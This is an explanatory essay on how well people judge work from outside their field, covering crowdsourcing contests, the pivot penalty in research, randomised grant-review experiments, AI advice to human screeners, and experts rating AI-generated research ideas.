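People from distant fields are hard to attract. In *Distance Dilemma in Innovation Crowdsourcing*, Ihl, Kleer and Reerink showed scientists real requests for proposals in nanotechnology, randomly assigned to be near to or far from their own fields. They measured distance by comparing the topics of the requests with those of more than 900,000 papers. The scientists paid less attention to the distant problems, and to take part in them they wanted more prize money and the right to license their inventions to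 others. The outsiders who do enter on an open platform are therefore an unusual group.

Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014), in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, recruited 213 roofers, carpenters and inline skaters, who all use safety gear that is uncomfortable to wear. Every participant proposed ideas for all three groups' gear, so each was an insider on one problem and an outsider on two. This removed a source of bias, because any difference between insiders' and outsiders' ideas couldn't come from outsiders being cleverer or keener people.

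The outsiders' ideas were more novel. The difference was larger among the most novel ideas, and larger when the two markets had less in common. The gain in novelty was nearly two thirds as big as the gain from asking lead users, people who run into a need before the rest of the market. But the outsiders' ideas were less suitable for immediate use. Franke and colleagues had predicted this, because an outsider doesn't know the constraints and side effects that someone in the trade takes for granted.

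These were ideas for products, and their novelty was judged against what was already on sale. A roofer can therefore look original to skaters by describing something that every roofer knows. Franke and colleagues count this as one of two sources of the outsiders' advantage, the other being that outsiders are less fixed on the usual solutions. The source may not matter to a company, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the result as evidence that outsiders think more creatively.

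### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far researchers move from their own earlier work. For each paper, they counted how often its reference list cites each journal, and did the same for everything the author had published in the previous three years. If **p** is the list of counts for the new paper and **q** the list for the earlier ones, the size of the move, or pivot, is

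1 − (**p** · **q**) / (|**p**| |**q**|).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. A pivot of 0 means the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and a pivot of 1 means it cites none of the same journals. Suppose an author has cited journal A 60 times and journal B 80 times, and the new paper cites A 30 times and an unfamiliar journal C 40 times. The cosine is (60 × 30)/(100 × 50) = 0.36, so the pivot is 0.64. For a paper with several authors, Hill and colleagues average the authors' pivots. For patents, they use the technology classes of the cited patents instead of journals.

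A paper counts as a hit if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Across 25.8 million papers published from 1970 to 2015, the hit rate fell from 7.4% for papers with the smallest pivots from their authors' earlier work to 2.2% for those with the largest. On average, papers with the smallest pivots were in the 58th percentile for citations and those with the largest were in the 36th. The hit rate also fell as pivots grew larger across 1.72 million US patents.

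The pattern appeared in 93.5% of 153 scientific fields, and in most of them it has grown stronger over time. The ten exceptions contain 0.18% of the papers, and some are fields that journal lists represent poorly, such as visual arts, which relies on books. The pattern also holds for other measures of success. Among preprints posted from 2015 to 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, compared with about two thirds of those with the largest. Patents with large pivots also added less to their owners' stock market value on the day they were issued.

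Outsiders have no advantage at the very top of the distribution either, which matters more than a low average to someone looking for a few brilliant ones. Hill and colleagues found that papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely as those with large ones to pass each threshold from the top 10% to the top 0.1%, with a wider gap at the higher thresholds.

### Reputation, bad luck and late rewards

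Citations depend on who reads a paper as well as on how good it is, and readers might overlook a newcomer's good paper because the newcomer has fewer friends and admirers in the field. To test this, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same author had published in the same year and field, and then in the same year and journal. Both comparisons hold the author's general standing constant, and the stricter second one also holds the journal's prestige constant. The penalty persisted, and it remained substantial after they allowed for the authors' earlier citation record, career stage, team size, new collaborators and funding. These tests don't rule out a narrower effect of reputation, since even within one journal, specialists may look out for a colleague's next paper on the usual topic.

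People may also change direction because their work is already going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that pushed researchers to move. They took 13,455 retracted papers and followed scientists who had cited one of them before its retraction but had not written it. The comparison group had similar publication records and had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected scientists moved further from their earlier work than the comparison group did, and their hit rate fell.

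This is better evidence of cause and effect than the raw trend, but besides making scientists move, a retraction can discredit an idea they were relying on or waste a year of their work. Either could lower the impact of their later papers even if the distance they moved had no effect.

Another objection concerns timing. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of the working paper, praised the data but criticised the paper for under-exploring the benefits of pivoting and explanations such as the timing of rewards. Hill and colleagues partly answer this, because they found a similar penalty when they counted citations over two, five or ten years. However, a scientist who changes field may write a weak first paper there and a very good fifth one. The first counts as a large pivot, but the fifth counts as a small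 one because the scientist's previous three years of work are by then in the new field too. The measure therefore attributes much of the later benefit of moving to staying in the same field.

### Why outsiders might win contests but lose citations

The findings on contests and careers may be compatible because they measure different things. Contest results reflect the best of many entries, submitted by people who chose to enter and judged against criteria fixed in advance, whereas career data average over everyone who changes field, whatever their reason. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this explanation than for others.

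Taking the best of many candidates helps outsiders most if their work varies more than insiders' work. In the earlier selection example, where unfamiliar candidates had twice the spread, about one in six would clear a bar that 7.4% of familiar ones clear. Among the largest pivots, the actual share that clears it is 2.2%.

The data look much more like a simple shift downwards. If the quality of papers with small and large pivots follows two normal curves of the same width, the curves must be 0.57 standard deviations apart to match the two hit rates. Papers with small pivots should then be about three times as likely as those with large pivots to reach the top 10% and about seven times as likely to reach the top 0.1%, which is almost exactly what Hill and colleagues found. The average percentiles are a little further apart than this predicts, so large pivots may add some spread, but nowhere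 near enough to double it.

With curves like these, the best of about 570 papers with large pivots would be as good as the best of 100 with small pivots. An open call can sometimes reach outsiders and insiders in that ratio, and then an outsider may well have the best entry. But that can't explain the InnoCentive result, because Jeppesen and Lakhani compared individual submitters' chances of winning, and an outsider's chance doesn't rise because there are many other outsiders.

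Self-selection could explain it. Only about 7% of the people who opened a full problem statement on InnoCentive submitted anything. An insider might enter because the problem is in their area, while a crystallographer will probably spend a week on toxicology only if she already sees how her methods apply. In the experiment with roofers, carpenters and skaters, outsiders had not picked the problem and their ideas were less usable, which supports this explanation. The retraction study also fits, since it followed scientists whom events had pushed into changing field. But Jeppesen and Lakhani can't check whether distant readers were choosier about entering, because they know the distance only for people who submitted a solution.

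The contest problems were also selected, because companies mostly posted ones that their own specialists had failed to solve. This removes the cases where a standard approach works and insiders would have won. The career data isn't filtered this way, and most of its papers are on questions that specialists are well placed to answer. The pandemic offers a rough comparison, because it gave scientists in every field the same urgent new problem. For papers published in 2020, larger pivots went with less prestigious journals in 59.5% of fields when the subject was COVID-19, compared with 89.5% for other subjects. Some of that difference may be noise, since many fields had few COVID-19 papers, and the penalty for pivoting still held for COVID-19 research as a whole.

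The two sets of data also measure different distances. InnoCentive's scale measures how far the problem is from the solver's expertise, whereas a pivot measures how far an author's new sources are from their past ones. A toxicology problem is far from a crystallographer's expertise, but her pivot can be small if she applies her usual methods to it. If all her earlier references were to one journal, and her new paper divides its references equally between that journal and a toxicology journal, its pivot is only 0.29. She could win a contest as an outsider and count in the career data as someone who moved fairly little. Since most InnoCentive winners reused existing solutions, this may apply to many of them.

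Finally, a company can test a chemical against a specification, but a scientific paper has to persuade editors and then readers, who may be biased against work from outside their field. That bias could account for some of the penalty, although it doesn't easily explain the lower stock market value of patents with large pivots.

Self-selection and the choice of problems therefore seem to explain the findings better than greater variability in outsiders' work does. The findings may also conflict less than they appear to, because an advantage of 1.6 percentage points per step, among 320 people who mostly worked inside their own fields, could easily be zero. The penalty for large pivots is far more certain. An overseer therefore has little reason to expect better work merely because it comes from far outside the field, but has good reason to let distant solvers try a problem that specialists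 have failed to solve, if their answers can be reliably tested.

### Solvers without a field

Neither dataset includes an AI system, and it isn't obvious how to place one on either scale. A language model trained on the literature of every field has no single area of expertise from which to measure solver distance, and no previous three years of papers from which to measure a pivot. Such a model might largely avoid the pivot penalty if the penalty comes from the time a person needs to learn a new subject. But if it comes from missing the practical knowledge that specialists never write down, the penalty might apply to the model in every field.

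An AI system also doesn't choose which problems to attempt, as InnoCentive's solvers did. They gave up days or weeks with no guarantee of payment, so most people with nothing to offer had a reason to stay away. A model will usually answer whatever problem it gets, at little cost, even if an overseer asks for a thousand answers. The overseer or a verifier would then have to do the screening that solvers did for InnoCentive's clients.

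Both records also measure success by the judges' verdict, which can be wrong. An entry that would have worked counts as an outsider's failure if the firm turned it down, as does a good paper by a newcomer that readers ignored. A solution that later proved useless counts as a success if a firm paid for it. Estimating how often judges make such mistakes requires experiments in which several judges assess the same work.

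## Randomised experiments on reviewers

Funding agencies normally send a proposal to people who know its subject, so specialists and outsiders rarely judge the same work. That makes it hard to learn how a reviewer's field affects their judgement. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by helping a US medical school run a real grant competition that randomly assigned reviewers to proposals.

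### Grant proposals and random reviewers

The school asked for new research ideas on endocrine disease, which affects the body's hormones. It received 150 single-author proposals, averaging about six pages, and awarded $2,500 to each of the top twelve. The 142 reviewers were medical researchers who averaged about a hundred publications each. About a third had published on endocrine disease, a third had not but had a co-author who had, and a third had no link to the subject. Each reviewer received a random set of 15 proposals, making 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was judging it.

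Boudreau and colleagues hired a librarian to tag each proposal with standard medical index terms. They measured evaluator distance by comparing these terms with those attached to the reviewer's own papers, using the angle between the two lists, as in the measure of how far scientists pivot. They measured novelty as the share of all possible pairs of a proposal's terms that had never appeared together in a database of about 21 million articles. A proposal with 12 terms has 66 pairs, so if 11 of them are new, the share is one sixth.

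Reviewers whose expertise was further from a proposal's topic gave it higher scores. Those who had never published on endocrine disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. Between the closest pairing of reviewer and proposal and the most distant, the expected score rose by 1.1 points, or by 0.86 points once Boudreau and colleagues allowed for some reviewers being more lenient in general. The second figure has a wide margin of error, from roughly 0.2 to 1.5. Because reviewers received proposals at random, the difference can't be due to specialists receiving worse ones.

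Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more than other reviewers do, and that most of what they additionally notice is faults. An author will make the promise of an idea clear to any reader, but it may take someone who has worked with a particular hormone to realise that the proposed blood test can't detect it at the relevant dose. A reviewer from a more distant field misses this problem and scores the proposal on its promise.

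The researchers also checked two other explanations. Specialists did not seem to be marking down their competitors, because the effect appeared in nearly every reviewer, was no stronger for novel proposals close to the reviewer's own work, and did not vary with the reviewer's seniority. Distance also seemed to do more than make judgements less precise, because distant reviewers' scores had a different average but the same spread.

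That last result fits poorly with the assumption in the earlier selection examples that overseers make larger random errors on unfamiliar work. However, scatter is a poor guide to accuracy. A reviewer who understood nothing and gave every proposal a 6 would have no scatter, but would not help identify the best one.

Nobody knows which of the 150 proposals were good, so the experiment can't show whether distant reviewers scored too high or specialists too low. Boudreau and colleagues offer some indirect evidence in the specialists' favour. They ranked the proposals by the closest reviewer's score alone and found that each one moved an average of 32 places from its position in the full group's ranking. (Two unrelated rankings of 150 items would differ by about 50 places.) Among the better proposals, the two rankings differed even more after they corrected the specialists' scores for individual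 leniency and for distance. The disagreement therefore probably wasn't just noise, though it could still be a consistent mistake by the specialists.

Reviewers sometimes favour work close to their own rather than judging it more harshly. In a 2015 study that Boudreau and colleagues discuss, Danielle Li found that the US National Institutes of Health was more likely to fund proposals that cited members of the reviewing committee. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that scientists favour AI-generated ideas resembling their own. The committees in Li's study knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together, so loyalty may have outweighed fault-finding. Yet their decisions on the proposals that cited them also matched a citation-based measure of quality more closely, so being close to the work apparently made them better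 informed as well as more biased.

### The penalty for novelty

Boudreau and colleagues estimate that the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, with most of the difference coming from the top fifth for novelty. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. They attribute the lower scores to experts judging new ideas by rules they learned on familiar ones, which fail when an idea is too different.

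The evidence for this effect is much weaker than for distance, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. Boudreau and colleagues instead adjusted for the topic, the author's publication record and features such as the number of references. They had the necessary data for only 689 reviewer-proposal pairs. Each proposal had about 14 reviewers, so those pairs represent about fifty proposals. Without adjustments, the penalty is 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, so it could easily be zero.

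Boudreau and colleagues argue that an omitted factor is less likely to be producing the penalty, because adding controls generally made the estimate more negative. That is reasonable, but the effect grows tenfold with a long list of controls and about fifty proposals, so it needs replicating before anyone relies on it. They also can't rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

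If both effects are real, reviewers can misjudge an unfamiliar solution in either direction. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in endocrinology with a textbook method from fluid dynamics. The method is far from an endocrinologist's expertise but may not be very novel, so the likely mistake is to miss a flaw that a fluid dynamicist would catch. If the solution instead combines ideas that nobody has put together before, the penalty for novelty may outweigh reviewers' generosity towards work far from their own expertise. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that either effect changes the size of the other.

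Boudreau and colleagues also found that scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for ordinary ones, and they ask whether reviewers can perceive in advance how much the true value of novel proposals varies. In the selection model, that variation made an unfamiliar pool worth searching. If reviewers can't perceive it, a funder that wants a few outstanding novel projects will struggle to find them from reviewers' scores.

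### Advice from an AI system

Reviewers miss things, so an obvious response is to help them. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a test of this at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds ventures with a social purpose. The researchers took 48 of the 531 submissions to its 2024 health equity challenge and asked 228 people to decide which should go through to the next round. The participants were 72 staff, judges and others affiliated with MIT Solve, 113 business undergraduates, and 43 people from a leadership programme for first-generation students.

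Screeners applied five criteria. Three were fairly objective: whether the solution had reached the prototype stage, whether it addressed the challenge, and whether it used technology. The other two, which MIT Solve's staff regarded as matters of opinion, were whether the application was complete and intelligible and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, assessed every submission against each criterion. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no advice, the model's verdicts alone, or the verdicts with written reasons. Together the screeners made 3,002 decisions.

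| | No advice | Verdict only | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions passed by screeners | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Agreement with the AI overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when the AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when it recommended rejection on objective criteria | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Agreement when it recommended rejection on subjective criteria | 24% | 44% | 56% |

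The written reasons made a clear difference only when the model recommended rejection on subjective grounds. The overall pattern was much the same for people affiliated with MIT Solve as for everyone else, so knowing the programme didn't stop the advice from influencing them.

The model was much stricter than the people. It passed 20 of the 48 submissions (42%), partly because Lane and colleagues had set its threshold to match MIT Solve's aim of screening out more than half. People who had seen no advice passed 68%. They agreed with the model 54% of the time, only slightly more than the 47% expected if both had judged at random at those rates. When people could see the model's verdicts, agreement rose by 19 percentage points to 73%. A manager who saw only that last figure might mistakenly conclude that human reviewers were independently confirming the model's judgement.

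### Did the advice improve decisions?

The results changed as the researchers revised their analysis. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported that people made better decisions with AI advice than without it, whether they saw the AI's verdicts alone or verdicts with reasons, and that the reasons added no further benefit. They also found that persuasive and consistent reasons led people to agree with the model. Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, described a more recent analysis in the abstract for a November 2026 talk at TECHNIS, an innovation research group. In that analysis, the verdicts alone improved decisions but the verdicts with reasons did not.

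The model's written reasons failed to help because people followed its rejections too readily, including wrong ones, and so turned down more good submissions. The researchers found that written reasons led to fewer productive overrides, their term for correctly going against the model's advice. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes their explanation that the reasons work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

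Time pressure may have contributed to the harm. Screeners saw a countdown of two and a half minutes for each submission, and a rationale of about 200 words takes most of a minute to read. Those who were shown rationales may have spent that minute on the model's argument instead of the application. If so, the harm might shrink when reviewers have much more time.

Whether a decision counts as good or bad here also depends on expert opinion. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that four human experts supplied the benchmark. A "wrongly rejected" submission is therefore one that the experts would have advanced, and nobody yet knows whether it would have worked. This matters most for unusual ideas. Lane and colleagues' 2025 abstract warns that explanations may increase the rejection of unconventional solutions with high potential. If the four experts also undervalued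 such solutions, the benchmark would not count some of those rejections as errors.

The kind of error people made also depended on how strict the model was. A lenient model with equally persuasive reasons might have led them to accept too many bad submissions instead. But strictness may be common in this kind of screening. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) found that a language model wrongly excluded more grant proposals than a simpler method based on word frequencies.

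### When reasons help

Other experiments have also broadly found that written reasons make people rely on AI more without making them more accurate. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found this at every level of persuasiveness tested, and reported early signs that the most persuasive reasons might do harm.

A more dramatic result has held up less well. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answers, but 37.5% when it gave only a probability of being right. The first version of the researchers' paper reported a "Persuasion Paradox". In their August 2026 revision, the differences between the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055), and they concluded that no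 single kind works everywhere.

Explanations can also help people know when they are right. DHInsights reports a study in which explanations from a language model did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, but the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better. This could help an overseer who can ask for a second opinion when unsure.

People seem more likely to check an AI's explanation when doing so saves them more work. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, the researcher Helena Vasconcelos discusses an experiment in which people could check an AI's answer about a passage by doing the reading task themselves or by examining the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, so people accepted the answer without checking it. She expects people to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task.

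That fits the MIT Solve results. Screeners can check the application if the written reason for a rejection is that the venture has no prototype, but they have nothing specific to check if the reason is that the proposal isn't good enough for an outside reviewer. Written reasons changed the most verdicts in cases of the second kind. Screeners who clicked around more were also more likely to overrule an explained rejection on objective grounds, although those who already disagreed may have gone looking for evidence.

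An explanation of an unfamiliar solution is therefore most useful if it points to something the overseer can test. A non-specialist would have to take it on trust that a new alloy will be stronger because of its grain structure, but could hang weights from a sample to check that it holds 40 kilograms where the existing alloy holds 30.

### Why vigilance gets more expensive

Checking an AI's work takes effort, and people have less reason to make that effort when the AI is nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School modelled what this means for employers. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. An employer may then rationally accept occasional failures, delay using the better system, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps reviewers alert.

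A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose checking an output costs the reviewer $1 of effort and always reveals any error. The employer can't see whether the reviewer checked, but withholds the fee for any output that later proves wrong. If one output in ten is wrong, a reviewer who skips the check loses the fee one time in ten, so a fee of $10 is just enough to make checking worthwhile. If one in a thousand is wrong, the fee has to be $1,000.

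Now suppose each missed error costs the employer $50,000. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a check costs $1 of effort and prevents an average loss of $50, so it is worth doing, but the employer won't pay $1,000 for it. With these numbers, the same problem arises at any error rate between one in 50,000 and about one in 224.

The employer could instead pay $1,000 for each error a reviewer catches, which would cost only $1 per output on average. But the employer would have to know that the error was real, and with an unfamiliar solution it may be unable to tell a subtle flaw from a made-up objection.

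The employer could also plant known errors. If one output in ten contained a planted error, the necessary fee would fall back to about $10, and the employer would learn how many of the planted errors its reviewers catch. Okoone recommends this kind of test. It works best when the planted errors resemble the AI's real errors, but an employer who doesn't understand the solutions may not know what the real errors look like.

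The Wharton summary suggests using AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. This is good advice for routine work, but it is harder to follow when the system attempts something nobody has done before, because there is no record of where it fails.

Even a diligent reviewer can become too confident when an AI agrees with them. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, describes a model by Dingwen Kong and colleagues at MIT in which people don't realise that the AI's advice repeats what they already know. Suppose a reviewer starts from even odds and comes to think the odds are three to one that a proposal will fail, and an AI independently reaches the same figure. Combining the two assessments gives odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance of failure. But if the AI's assessment rests on the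 same papers the reviewer has read, it adds nothing, and the chance is still 75%. Kong and colleagues suggest that in such cases the interface could show the AI's uncertainty and prompt the reviewer to consult other sources.

### Remedies for reviewers

Adding more reviewers reduces the effect of their independent errors but doesn't remove a bias they all share. In the grant experiment, scores varied with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points after allowing for differences between proposals and between reviewers. If those errors are independent, averaging the scores of 14 reviewers reduces the standard deviation to about 0.45 points. But if all 14 come from distant fields and each scores a proposal 0.86 points too high, their average is also 0.86 points too high. Boudreau and colleagues make the same point about shared bias in judging novelty.

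They suggest relying more on the closest experts while correcting each score for the reviewer's usual leniency and distance from the proposal. This puts reviewers on a common scale but doesn't establish whose scale is right. For novelty, they propose coaching reviewers about their own limits and giving them a statistical measure of how unusual a proposal is. Their experiment didn't test either idea.

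Better use of existing scores can help without any new reviewers. A working paper listed by the European Business Schools Librarian's Group analyses 74,436 ideas that experts had rated in advertising contests. Its method would have reduced the experts' work by 28.4%. Most of the saving came from giving more weight to the scores that best predicted the clients' final choices, and little came from its language model. The study wasn't a randomised trial. It also measures success by what clients chose, so the method could repeat their prejudices.

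Several of the MIT Solve screeners suggested that reviewers form their own opinion before seeing the model's advice. Lane and colleagues like the idea but point out that it would take more time and effort. Recording those first opinions would also let an organisation see how often reviewers agree with the model before its advice influences them, and look hardest at the cases where they don't.

Another approach is to give reviewers the arguments on both sides. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites fact-checking research in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when they saw reasons a claim might be true and reasons it might be false. It also reviews earlier experiments in which some ways of making people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance. However, people liked these methods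 less, and some remedies took longer.

The MIT Solve experiment can't show whether structured criteria help, because every screener used the same five criteria, with or without advice. It does show that a checklist is no safeguard if one of its items is whether the solution is "good enough". Without advice, screeners rejected only 24% of the submissions that the model would have failed on subjective criteria. Seeing the model's verdict alone raised that to 44%, and adding a paragraph of fluent prose raised it to 56%.

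## Experts judging AI research ideas

At MIT Solve, an AI system helped people judge proposals that other people had written. Proposals written by an AI system may be familiar, because a language model learns from what people have already published. Bao, Evans and colleagues showed in a survey that scientists favour AI ideas resembling their own. They also measured how far the AI ideas differed from one another.

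### How varied AI ideas are

Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. They used a language model to extract from each one the puzzle it addressed, its background and the authors' hypotheses. They then gave the puzzle and background, but not the hypotheses, to 26 language models and asked each for hypotheses. They dropped any background that revealed the authors' answer. They sent each paper's author five clearly different AI hypotheses to score on novelty, feasibility, the probability that the idea was true, and willingness to adopt it. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of scores.

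Nineteen of the 26 models answered immediately, and their hypotheses for any given paper were very similar. Models from the same company were no more alike than models from different ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced hypotheses that differed more from each other, from the first group's and from the scientists'. The data don't show whether reasoning models propose a wider range of hypotheses than scientists do. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

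None of the models proposed null hypotheses as often as the scientists did. A null hypothesis holds that one thing has no effect on another. Bao and colleagues attribute this gap to the published record. Journals favour positive results, and much of what researchers know about dead ends stays in notebooks and rejected grant applications, where no model can learn from it.

### What the scientists preferred

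Bao and colleagues measured how close in meaning the AI's idea was to the scientist's own hypothesis, on a scale where 1 means identical. When one idea was 0.1 closer than another, the same scientist rated it about 0.34 points more likely to be true and 0.32 points less novel, on a nine-point scale. In deciding whether to adopt an idea, scientists gave its probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty, so they favored the closer idea. The published estimates, when combined, imply that an idea that is 0.1 closer gains about 0.23 points in willingness to adopt. More than half of that gain is a preference for the closer idea that the three quality scores don't account for.

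Some of this preference may come from knowledge rather than bias. The scientists had already written their papers, so they usually knew how their own hypotheses had fared. If the data had supported a hypothesis, an AI idea close to it was more likely to be true. The extra liking is harder to defend, although three scores can't capture everything a scientist knows about an idea. Highly cited scientists were also less willing than other scientists to adopt AI ideas, even though they rated the ideas' quality about the same.

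This doesn't contradict the grant experiment, in which reviewers closer to a topic gave lower scores. That experiment compared different reviewers of the same proposal, while Bao and colleagues compared different ideas judged by the same specialist.

### Automated judges

Asking thousands of scientists to rate ideas is slow, so many researchers use language models instead. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions they had given the scientists. The closest model's ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the scientists' ratings and accounted for about 12% of the variation in them. The models scored nearly every idea in the upper middle of the scale.

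Bao and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify which of two ideas a scientist had rated higher. When the models scored each idea separately, they mostly did worse than a coin toss, probably because so many of their scores tied. When asked to compare the two ideas directly, the models were right 53% to 61% of the time, but their answers changed when the researchers reworded the question.

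A small open model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In biology, it picked the scientist's preferred idea 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. By comparison, two reviewers of the same pair of conference papers agreed on which was better 61% of the time. This benchmark is loose because conference reviewers judge finished papers. The trained model also beat the best direct comparison by only about three to eight points. Still, expert taste is evidently regular enough for a model to learn some of it.

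Even a model that predicted scientists' ratings perfectly would predict only their judgments, because none of the 25,139 sets of scores records whether a hypothesis turned out to be true. If scientists undervalue ideas unlike their own, a laboratory that screens ideas with such a model will undervalue them too, and on a much larger scale. An untrained AI judge has other weaknesses. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a finding that language models' reviews focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. Bao and colleagues add that when similar models propose and judge the ideas, their agreement may only reflect what they have in common.

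### A contest between a crowd and GPT-4

A study of business ideas found similar results with less specialised judges. For *The Crowdless Future?*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024) ran an open contest for ideas about the circular economy, in which firms reuse materials instead of throwing them away. The contest attracted 125 people from a range of industries. The researchers also prompted GPT-4, as it stood in summer 2023, to produce competing entries. They then recruited 300 outside evaluators and gave each a random 13 of the 234 solutions, so each solution received about 17 assessments.

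The evaluators found the human entries more novel, both on average and among the most novel entries. They rated the GPT-4 entries higher for strategic viability, financial value, environmental value and overall quality. The published paper calls these entries "human-AI" because people guided the model with prompts. An earlier working paper by Boussioux and colleagues called them "AI".

The working paper offers a reason for the split. GPT-4 tends towards the most common patterns in its training data, and OpenAI then trained it further on people's ratings of its answers, which pushed it towards text with broad appeal. Human entrants have more varied experience, so their ideas vary more and the most unusual ones are more unusual than GPT-4's. If that is right, the evaluators' quality ratings are hard to interpret, because a system trained to earn good ratings could have earned them by having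 better ideas or by describing its ideas better. Nobody started any of the businesses, so the ratings can't be checked against results.

Some of the sameness came from how people used the model. Boussioux and colleagues got better results when they told GPT-4 to make each idea different from its previous ones than when they asked for each idea separately.

### Searching for ideas that nobody was about to have

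A stronger remedy is to build a system that deliberately looks for unfamiliar ideas. Sourati and Evans did this for materials by avoiding combinations that scientists could easily reach through their collaborations and past papers. Their method fails in AI research, where people publish so broadly that nearly any two concepts are at most two steps apart in the network that links them. *The Alien Space of Science*, by Alejandro Artiles and colleagues, replaces the network with two trained models.

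Artiles and colleagues used a language model to break 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of technique, such as an explanation of why a single artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated things. They grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms". A paper contains about three atoms on average, so they treated every set of three as a possible research idea, which gives 3,353,896 candidates.

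The first model gives each candidate a coherence score. It learns from real papers to predict the next atom from those before it, and the score for a set *S* of *n* atoms is the average log probability:

*C*(*S*) = (1/*n*) × [log *p*(*a*₁) + log *p*(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + … + log *p*(*aₙ* | *a*₁, …, *aₙ*₋₁)].

If the third atom almost never appears in papers that contain the first two, its probability is tiny and the score falls.

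The second model estimates availability, or how well placed existing researchers are to think of the idea. Artiles and colleagues trained it by hiding some of the atoms in an author's past work and having it match them to the right author. It scores a new combination by comparing it with the profiles of 39,791 authors and taking the median of the best matches. Using the median prevents one prolific generalist from making a combination look available when no wider group could have produced it.

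The system then ranks the candidates by

*F* = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability,

with both scores in standard deviations from the average candidate. Suppose idea A scores 3 for coherence and 0.5 for unavailability, and idea B scores 1 and 2. With β at 0.3, A wins by 2.25 to 1.30. With β at 0.7, B wins by 1.70 to 1.25. Artiles and colleagues used 0.7 to generate their ideas, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, turned each chosen set of atoms into a short proposal.

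The proposals were more varied. By a standard measure of diversity, the system's 300 ideas amounted to about 225 distinct ones, compared with 57 when Claude Opus 4.7 chose the atoms itself in 300 separate attempts. When Claude could see all its earlier choices, its figure rose to 198, which closed most of the gap. This is the same lesson as in the contest with GPT-4.

Ten paid raters with postgraduate degrees scored ten ideas from each method, making 40 reviews. The system's ideas and Claude's tied on overall quality at 4.03. The raters thought the system's ideas were more novel and feasible, and Claude's more coherent and promising. Proposals based on randomly picked sets of atoms scored 3.75, slightly above the 3.68 for those based on sets chosen by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude wrote up all the proposals, including the random ones. With so few reviews, the differences could be due to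 chance, but they could also mean that raters respond as much to how well a proposal is written as to the idea in it.

### Predicting the papers of 2025

Artiles and colleagues also tested the scores against later papers. They rebuilt the system using only papers published before 2025, which left 191 atoms and 1,143,135 candidates. They then checked how many of its top 10,000 candidates were among the 2,424 different combinations that appeared in papers from 2025.

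With coherence alone (β = 0), the list included 762 of them, about 36 times as many as a random list would, but earlier papers had already used 733 of these combinations. Of the 1,411 combinations that no earlier paper contained, the list included 29, while a random list would have included about 12.

| β | 2025 combinations found | Of these, new in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
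| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Random list | 21 | 12 |

A moderate weight on unavailability (β) therefore helps the system find new combinations. One example is *Judge Decoding*, a paper on making language models faster that a leading conference selected for a talk. Its combination of atoms ranked 1,489th at β = 0 and first at β = 0.5. But at β = 0.6 the system found hardly more new combinations than chance would, and the ideas the raters saw came from β = 0.7.

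This could mean that the system fails at high settings, or that it succeeds, since an idea that researchers are unlikely to think of shouldn't turn up in their papers a year later. Checking predictions against later papers can therefore validate a system that imitates researchers, but it provides little evidence about one that avoids their likely ideas. Sourati and Evans had the same problem and used calculations from physics and biology to judge their most unfamiliar candidates.

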